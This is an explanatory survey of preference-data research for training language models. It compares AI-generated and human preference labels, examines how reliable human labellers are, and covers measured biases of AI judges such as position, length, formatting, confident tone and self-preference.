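Average accuracy can overstate the benefit of adding human preferences to AI feedback. When Cui and colleagues added three datasets of human preferences to UltraFeedback, their reward models' average accuracy on four tests rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the three tests that matched the added datasets. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

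AI labels also cost about a tenth as much as human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 per pair for GPT-4, including a second run with the order reversed, and $0.67 for a human label. At those rates, labelling the 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate uses 2023 prices and leaves out the cost of training labellers.

Lee and colleagues' results are good evidence that AI labels can replace crowd workers' labels on ordinary tasks, but the evidence has limits. They used an AI judge to help choose the final version of every policy, including the one trained on human labels. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement over SFT after they corrected for length. They still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

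### Copying the judge's answers instead

A strong model that can label preferences can also write the responses for SFT. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI labels add anything after SFT on the strong model's own responses. Many open models at the time were trained first on responses from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4, so an improvement in the second stage might come simply from switching to a better teacher.

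The experiments used several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and prompts from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the AI-feedback version, 10% of the prompts were used for SFT and the rest for DPO. Each DPO pair contained one response from the model that had written the SFT data and one from the model in training, and GPT-4 or Claude chose between them.

After SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, AI feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT responses and gave the labels, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude. The test even favoured preference training, since the same model, with the same prompt, gave the labels and judged the final responses.

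Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses were typically better than 80% of the possibilities, and the weak model's were better than 40%. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than learning from perfectly labelled pairs of the weak model's own responses. Those pairs almost never included an excellent response that a correct label could mark as preferred.

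The base model mattered too. After DPO on AI labels, Llama 7B had a win rate of 45.0% when trained on pairs of its own responses and 47.6% when trained on pairs from Mistral 7B. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the pairs changed each win rate by only 2.6 percentage points, so Llama's poor result probably came from the model and not from uninformative pairs.

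AI feedback can work without a stronger teacher to copy: Lee and colleagues' policy became more helpful with itself as the judge. They also used reinforcement learning on fresh responses, while Sharma and colleagues used offline DPO, which tends to gain less. Sharma and colleagues' finding applies most directly to a developer who has access to a much stronger model and a weak SFT dataset. That developer should improve the SFT data first, especially as a label can cost more than a response, because the judge has to read two responses before producing a label.

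Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human labels. People recognise good answers more easily than they write them, so their comparisons can contain information that their example answers lack.

### When AI labels contradict human ones

In a much less successful case from 2025, researchers used Llama 3.1 models to relabel part of Anthropic's harmlessness data. The 8-billion-parameter model reversed 53.3% of 5,000 human labels and the 70-billion-parameter model reversed 53.9%, while choosing labels at random would have reversed about 50%.

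A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on the original labels favoured the human choice in 64.8% of held-out pairs. With AI labels, this fell to 49.4% for the smaller judge and 47.7% for the larger. Discarding pairs in which a reference model favoured the rejected response raised these figures to 60.1% and 57.2%.

Lee and colleagues' judge had agreed with about 70% of the human labels in similar data, so a language model can do this task. The way the models were asked is a more likely cause. The researchers describe their relabelling as a comparison of likelihoods, or how probable each response is as a continuation of the conversation. A harmful response can be very probable, particularly after a user has asked for something harmful over several turns. If the models were never asked about harm, their labels did not measure harmlessness.

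The test also treats the human labels as correct. Some of the reversals could be improvements, because Anthropic's labellers had rewarded evasive responses. But at this level of agreement, the AI labels contain almost no information about what the labellers preferred. A few hundred human labels would have revealed the problem before training, since 400 pairs are enough to measure agreement to within about five percentage points.

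### Which values the labels pass on

AI labels are now routine in open models. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a language model judged half of the DPO pairs for Olmo 3, and GPT-4o was the only judge for Tülu 3's preference data. Developers continue to build new DPO datasets, such as the separate ones that *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Larger laboratories also use AI judges, as in the earlier example of DeepSeek-V4.

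The judge's instructions partly determine what the policy learns. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, trained Llama 3.2 3B under 41 conditions with the same training settings. In each condition, GPT-OSS-120B scored new responses against a rubric specific to that condition. The 30,823 prompts came from two preference datasets, but the training did not use the human choices in them, so the reward was determined by the rubric and how the judge applied it.

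Bai and colleagues argue that written principles make it easier to inspect what the labels are meant to reward, since a list of 16 principles is far easier to read and summarise than tens of thousands of human labels. The list shows the judge model's instructions, but not how the model applies them. When a principle asks for the more "ethical" response, the choice depends heavily on what the judge learned about ethics in pretraining and later tuning.

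The judge's training can matter even on subjects that the instructions never mention. *How Language Models Learn Taste* tested which brands and products models pick when asked to choose. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time before any tuning, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO. DPO also moved Tülu 3's brand picks 8 percentage points closer to GPT-4o's (90% interval: 2 to 14).

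The researchers searched 260,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs for requests for advice and found only three preferred responses that named the brand the model later picked. Tülu 3's data contained similarly few. A judge model's preferences may therefore pass to the policy through labels on unrelated questions, though the search could have missed indirect associations in the responses. The researchers also had to compare Tülu 3 with a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that labelled its data.

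Lambert describes preference training as largely concerned with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Instructions to an AI judge are least likely to cover these fully, and where they don't, the label depends on the judge's own preferences.

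## How reliable human preference labels are

Studies of AI labels usually measure how often an AI judge agrees with people, which is a good test only if the people's labels are reliable. Researchers check human labels by comparing labellers with one another, with an expert or with their own earlier answers. Each of these comparisons misses some faults. Labellers who share a bias agree with one another, and a labeller who misunderstands the instructions may make the same mistake every time.

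### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, 20% prefer B, and every labeller records their own preference correctly. If *p* is the share who prefer A, two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which here is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Now suppose that everyone prefers A, but each labeller clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. Two labellers again agree 68% of the time. Nobody made a mistake in the first case and the noise rate is 20% in the second, yet the agreement is identical. Asking the same labellers again would tell the two apart. In the first case they would always repeat their choice, and in the second they would do so only 68% of the time.

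Agreement with an expert is just as ambiguous on questions of taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but also stress that there is usually no true answer to check a preference label against.

Labellers may also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement but would not remove a real difference in values.

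### Agreement in well-known datasets

The table gives agreement between people for several datasets. The newest figure comes from *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data. People checked the resulting pairs for 300 prompts.

| Preference data | Year | How often people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 2020 | 73–77% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | about 73% |
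| Anthropic's hh-rlhf | 2022 | 63% |
| UltraFeedback, 400 pairs checked by three students | 2023 | 55–58%, ties allowed |
| *TaP* | 2025 | almost 80% |

Labellers agree more often when a dataset pairs strong responses with weak ones than when it is full of close calls, so these figures do not rank the datasets by how careful their labellers were. Guessing gives 50% agreement with two options but only about 33% with three, so the UltraFeedback students did better than their figure suggests.

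Ties can considerably affect how often annotators appear to agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people comparing ideas gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they picked opposite winners just 10.0% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Some studies report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

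$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. When two raters choose between equally common options, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how models use remembered preferences, one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was zero because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance.

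### Whether labellers repeat their own choices

Few preference datasets contain repeated comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

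With two options, someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat 68% of their choices. Participants in this study could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been milder than a reversal. The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, though the Bradley-Terry model predicts less stable choices between closely matched responses. If 68% is typical, much of the disagreement between labellers may come from individuals answering inconsistently rather than from settled differences in taste.

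### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether some labels record a preference at all. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, draws on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for models' responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model's embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar prompts in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

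These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the researchers matched the prompts, but people were scoring the responses, which could differ. Someone who gives a low score to a wrong answer about South Africa's president and a high score to a correct one is expressing a preference. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined more closely, only 65 had identical responses. The paper also gives two different overall rates for PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs and 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and the median is close to the second.

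In PluriHarms, some of the differences between prompts were real. There were only seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Their classification implies that 106 of the 240 differences they counted as inconsistent were on those four pairs and in the expected direction.

The other three pairs give better evidence. The researchers judged that the two prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words, yet in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Differences in wording may still have mattered, since the first version mentioned ignoring alarms and scored 14.9 points higher on average. That explanation works less well for two questions about reverse-engineering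 software, whose average ratings were only 1.1 points apart although 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

### Four kinds of response

By the strictest test, PRISM contains 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four kinds and proposed a treatment for each.

| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
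|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the response or the task | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
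| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

A constructed preference may still be useful. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a weak preference for A. The researchers accept this argument but say it fails when there is no preference to measure, or when the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

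The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so the shares in the table do not estimate how common each kind is. They also inferred what people were thinking from the content. They classified all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about them, so the high count partly reflects that decision.

These scores can also be inconsistent when ordinary preference labels would not be. A person who scores two responses 80 and 60 one day and 50 and 30 the next has changed each score by 30 points, but would have chosen the same response on both days.

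### What happens when inconsistent labellers are left out

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variation in the person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Most people had a ratio below 1, meaning their ratings varied less within a theme than across randomly chosen prompts.

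The less consistent half of the participants rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. To see how this might affect a dataset, the researchers repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took their majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Leaving out the inconsistent participants reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did.

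Purely random inconsistency would not make ratings more lenient, so this result suggests a shared bias. But the ratio may classify careful raters as inconsistent. Suppose one person rates every prompt about drugs at 90, while another gives 20 to a mild one and 95 to a dangerous one. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme because that person distinguishes between the prompts. Removing such people would raise the average harm rating without making the labels more accurate.

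The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found no easy way to screen people in advance, since age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency.

### Fatigue, speed and inattention

Tiredness or carelessness could explain why labellers give unstable answers, but most of the measurements come from other kinds of labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about ten weeks later. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which may mean they were paying less attention.

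The best predictor of the decline in agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines made the students spread the later batches over more days. Those batches also came after weeks of repetitive work, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of delay and fatigue. The median time between labels also fell, from about 20 seconds to less than 9, but speed did not explain the decline because the biggest increase in speed came while agreement was still high.

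*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that seven people comparing pairs of model responses took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, with individual medians from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The researchers kept the data from one very fast participant, an English major and professional reader, whose pace was steady and whose removal barely changed the overall result. A developer who discarded labels for speed alone might therefore lose good ones. However, agreement in the group was low, and these checks could not rule out careless answers as a cause.

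The only figures on how much preference label quality falls per hour come from *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), which promotes a format that also records uncertainty. It reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour with ordinary two-way choices, 0.06 with a five-point scale and 0.03 with the new format. Each format had only five labellers, so the differences could easily come from the people rather than the format.

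None of these comparisons measures the effect of time pressure, which would require giving similar labellers different time limits. Inattention is unlikely to explain all the inconsistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. They gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks, so they were clearly reading them. But when ordinary pairs were repeated in reverse order, they gave the same overall rating in only 16 of 24 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also found inconsistency among people who had passed attention checks.

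### A hypothesis about working conditions

If labellers tire at different times and in different ways, much of the resulting error is random. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose the more serious possibility that stressful working conditions could shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction. For instance, labellers under strain might favour responses that validate a user's feelings immediately and postpone practical advice.

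In their model, a fraction *f* of labels comes from labellers under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ. The average probability then changes from *p*₀ to

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the probability of choosing one response by 15 percentage points in those labels, an even 50–50 split becomes 53–47 overall. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift, as with any shared bias.

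Agreement checks would almost certainly miss this shift. By the formula given earlier, two labellers agree 50% of the time on an even split and 50.2% of the time on a 53–47 split. If the shift strengthens an existing majority from 80% to 83%, agreement rises from 68% to 72%, so the biased labels look more reliable. Repeating questions would not reveal the shift either if labellers were under the same strain both times.

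Labellers who work under shared conditions can also provide less information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. They assume the correlation, which nobody has measured among preference labellers.

The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Content moderators and safety labellers often handle disturbing material under heavy workloads with little support. Some of them may also label preferences, and preference prompts can involve abuse or suicide. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about strain in preference ranking, and they present no data on whether strain changes labels.

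The hypothesis most directly predicts that labellers will favour unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require companies' records of who labelled what and when. An audit could check whether labellers' choices drift during a session, or whether many labellers' choices change at once after distressing prompts increase. The hypothesis would be weaker if choices stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and instructions.

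The planned pilot study would check whether the measures of emotional style are reliable, but it would not test this prediction. It would apply the measures to 15 responses to each of 200 prompts, five from each of three versions of Tülu 3. Because GPT-4o supplied Tülu 3's preference labels, the pilot could show whether an AI judge passes on such a style, but not whether strained people created it.

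### Test questions

Developers can mix in questions with known answers to identify careless labellers. For *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) hired 90 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to choose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were test questions. Half of the participants got test questions that looked like the others, while the rest got the same two pairs with an added instruction saying which response to select.

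| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven comparisons: passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells the labeller what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless participants somewhat better, perhaps because an explicit instruction is easy to spot. But the other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment does not show that people who pass give better labels when the better response is hard to pick.

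A test question cannot measure a labeller's care if people divide evenly on the pair, since either choice is reasonable. The way developers find clearer questions can also bias the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues selected pairs on which an existing reward model was nearly certain. If that model favoured long responses, labellers who do not share the bias could fail some of the questions and be excluded.

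### Expert checks and repeated questions

An expert can check a sample of each labeller's work, but when preferences between two responses are nearly even, agreement with the expert is weak evidence that the labeller was careful. Suppose labellers and experts both prefer one response 60% of the time. A careful labeller then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and someone who chooses at random agrees 50% of the time. If labellers and experts both prefer one response 95% of the time, the careful labeller agrees about 90% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per labeller, even knowing exactly how often people prefer each response. The fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, required far fewer.

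They recommend repeating questions instead. In their model, a labeller reads a share η of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Even a careful labeller sometimes changes their answer, which a second number, δ, represents. The probability of giving the same answer twice is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

When δ is 0.1, someone who reads every pair repeats 95% of their choices, while someone who reads only half of the pairs repeats 72.5%. This difference is the same whether or not other people share their taste.

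This advantage depends on careful labellers rarely changing their minds. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that they often change their minds on close pairs. If its participants read everything carefully, the 58.6% rate for slight preferences implies a δ of about 0.83, and a careful labeller would look much like one choosing at random. Repeated questions, like expert checks, therefore work best on clear pairs.

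Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and the repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful labellers, because an observed self-agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Repeats also don't reveal a consistent bias.

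### Pay, ties and expert labellers

The case for tying pay to these checks is still theoretical. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a labeller who weighs the reward for careful work against the effort it takes. In their model, a company can pay a fixed bonus for passing a check or make pay rise steadily with the score. As the number of checked labels *n* grows, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks roughly as 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the fixed bonus and 1/*n* with pay that rises with the score. The fixed bonus does worse because it gives labellers no reason to take more care than they need to pass.

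Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn the same bonus, worth half the basic payment, so the experiment does not show whether the bonus improved anyone's work. If labellers were instead paid for agreeing with an expert or the majority, those with unusual preferences would earn more by guessing what others want than by answering honestly.

Labellers who can call a tie don't have to invent a preference. In the research-idea comparisons, most disagreements involved a tie rather than opposite choices, a distinction that a forced choice can hide. Ghafouri and colleagues cite surveys in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the answers. But a tie may mean that two responses are equally good, that the labeller has no opinion or that they want to finish quickly. The usual reward-model and DPO losses also require a winner, so developers have to discard ties or train on them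 as 50% soft labels.

Expert labellers are most useful when a correct answer exists but ordinary labellers cannot recognise it, as with a medical claim or a subtle bug in code. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to check every labeller thoroughly could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts. On questions of tone or humour, an expert's choice is just another preference, and experts with the same training may share a bias.

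## Errors and biases of AI judges

Any bias in an AI judge can affect every label it gives. Judges commonly favour a response for its position, length, formatting or confident tone, and they also tend to favour text they generated themselves.

### Testing for one bias at a time

Researchers isolate a bias by changing something that should not affect which response is better and checking whether the verdict changes. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve biases this way. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of responses that people have already compared. For biases of style, a language model adds the feature, such as extra length, to the worse response and removes it from the better one. A stronger model then checks that the better response is still better. Two people reviewed 100 of the altered pairs and found that the original ranking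 still held in 97.

The table shows how often each change turned a judge's correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting | Concrete detail | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
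| Kimi K2 | 25.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Prometheus 7B | 30.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

A judge that resists one bias may be prone to another. Kimi K2 did better than o4-mini on length bias but much worse on position bias. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, did worse than most of the general-purpose models. Reward models have similar weaknesses, which their accuracy does not reveal. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the unaltered pairs, but altering the pairs reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

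Some of these reversals probably have little to do with bias. Over all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for verdicts that change by chance by sending every original prompt to the judge twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain repeat from the share that change when the prompt is altered. If swapping two responses changes 8% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 5%, the order accounts for 3 percentage points. They also add some features, such as padding, to the better response as well as the worse one, because a judge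 that marks padding down would look unbiased if only the worse responses had any.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Researchers test for it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the responses hardly changed their verdicts.

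Position can still strongly affect the verdict when the responses are close and the judge has to pick a winner. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all about a tenth as long as the article. When shown each pair in both orders, the judges chose the same position both times on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). These pairs were barely more alike than the others, so a developer could not have found them by measuring the summaries' similarity.

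The slot the judges favoured depended largely on the layout of the prompt, so a preference for the first response is not a fixed property of a judge. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, stuck to the second slot 3.6 times as often as to the first when the article came last, and to the first slot 52 times as often as to the second when the article came first.

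In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical responses and found almost no preference for either position. But the judges could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict on identical text, so the test could miss a position effect on responses that are similar but not identical. Soumik also had the judges compare 400 response pairs from MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human labels, in both orders. Recording a tie whenever the two verdicts differed raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points.

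The strength of position bias also depends on the criterion being judged. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that judges favoured the option presented first in every language, but this bias was more than three times as strong when they assessed relevance as when they assessed naturalness.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for the longer response beyond what its content justifies. Longer responses can also be better, so counting how often they win does not isolate the bias. Soumik used two kinds of pair to separate length from quality. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, with an average of 178 words instead of 64 and no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, one response was a complete answer and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better.

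The table's padding and formatting scores are the share of verdicts favouring the padded or formatted version minus the share favouring the other version, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
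| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version. Claude's score is a difference of six pairs out of 50, so it may be chance, but Claude clearly does not share Llama's bias. A developer who applied the same length penalty to both judges would overcorrect Claude.

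Other studies simply count how often the longer answer wins, and their figures vary widely. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank the answers of five versions of Llama 3.1 8B against principles drawn from a public consultation. The longer answer won 53.7% of the 149,290 pairs implied by those rankings, a mild effect. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won about 74% of the time before they controlled for length, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. It won 57% of the time once the summarising models had revised their drafts to a fixed length. The gap between 53.7% and 74% could be due to different judges, different tasks or real differences in quality, since a longer summary can cover more of an article.

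The effect of answer length can also vary between tasks within one field. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for position and for which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in the ranking on one set of questions and up to 3.0 places on a set of medical conversations.

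People like longer responses too, so *PRIMEAPE* measures each judge against human choices. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less. When people rated two responses as tied and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

### Formatting and concrete detail

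Formatting bias is a preference for headings, bullet points and bold type when the content is the same. Soumik wrote each answer once with markdown formatting and once in plain prose, and showed judges each pair in both orders. Claude and the two Gemini models had a much larger formatting bias than length bias. The formatting bias also depended on the subject. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but had no overall preference for creative writing.

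Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be legitimate. To check, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, readability alone does not easily explain why some AI judges chose markdown almost every time.

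Judges can also mistake concrete detail for accuracy. JudgeBiasBench tests this by adding exact figures and technical terms to the worse response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 almost always kept their correct verdicts, while Prometheus changed more than two thirds of its correct verdicts.

An ordinary test can hide a judge's bias towards more informative answers, because the more informative answer is often the correct one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies judges that compare answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% on a benchmark where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to barely above guessing.

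### Confident and emotional tone

To test for bias towards a confident tone, Zhou and colleagues added words such as "undoubtedly" to the worse response and removed them from the better one. This reversed 6% to 12% of correct verdicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and far more for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Prometheus. A judge with this bias rewards a model for sounding sure when it is wrong.

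Emotional tone had a larger effect on the typed decision models Lukassen and colleagues tested. These models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, and most are language models fine-tuned for the purpose. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The typed models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges, which makes them tempting for labelling large datasets, but they were more biased.

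### Preference for a judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality justifies. It is harder to measure than the other biases because nobody can change who wrote a response and leave everything else the same. If a judge prefers its own answers to another model's 65% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better.

One way to measure a judge's self-preference is to show the same pairs to other judges. If a judge chooses its own answers 65% of the time and the other judges choose them 60% of the time, only the 5-point difference looks like self-preference. Zarei and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-OSS-120b, which was both a summariser and a judge, and found no overall self-preference relative to the other judges. But judges with similar training may prefer the same style, which this comparison would not detect.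 Human labels are a better baseline where people can tell which answer is better.

Another approach is to make the answers as similar as possible. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer 50 questions under the same instructions about depth and style. The judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. Soumik warns that such answers may still differ in accuracy or completeness, so even a consistent preference would not have proved bias.

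Length further complicates the measurement of self-preference, since a judge that scores long answers higher will appear to favour its own if it also writes long ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, models showed less self-preference in one task when their answers were longer than usual, and more in the other. A figure for self-preference therefore applies only to the task on which it was measured.

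Lukassen and colleagues labelled the worse of two answers with a famous model's name and the better one with a weaker model's name. Several typed decision models chose the answer with the famous name. This test isolates the effect of the label, but a judge that recognises its own style could favour its own answers without one. Judges may also favour models related to them through training data, according to research cited in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026).

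### How judges compare with labellers

AI judges do not tire, and they usually repeat their judgements. Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank the answers to each question five times, shuffling the order each time. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.776, so two rankings put about 89% of pairs in the same order. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices. The two studies used different material, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

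Consistent labels can still be biased. If one of forty human labellers always picks the longer response, and all forty label the same number of pairs, the habit affects 2.5% of the labels, while the same habit in an AI judge that labels every pair affects all of them.

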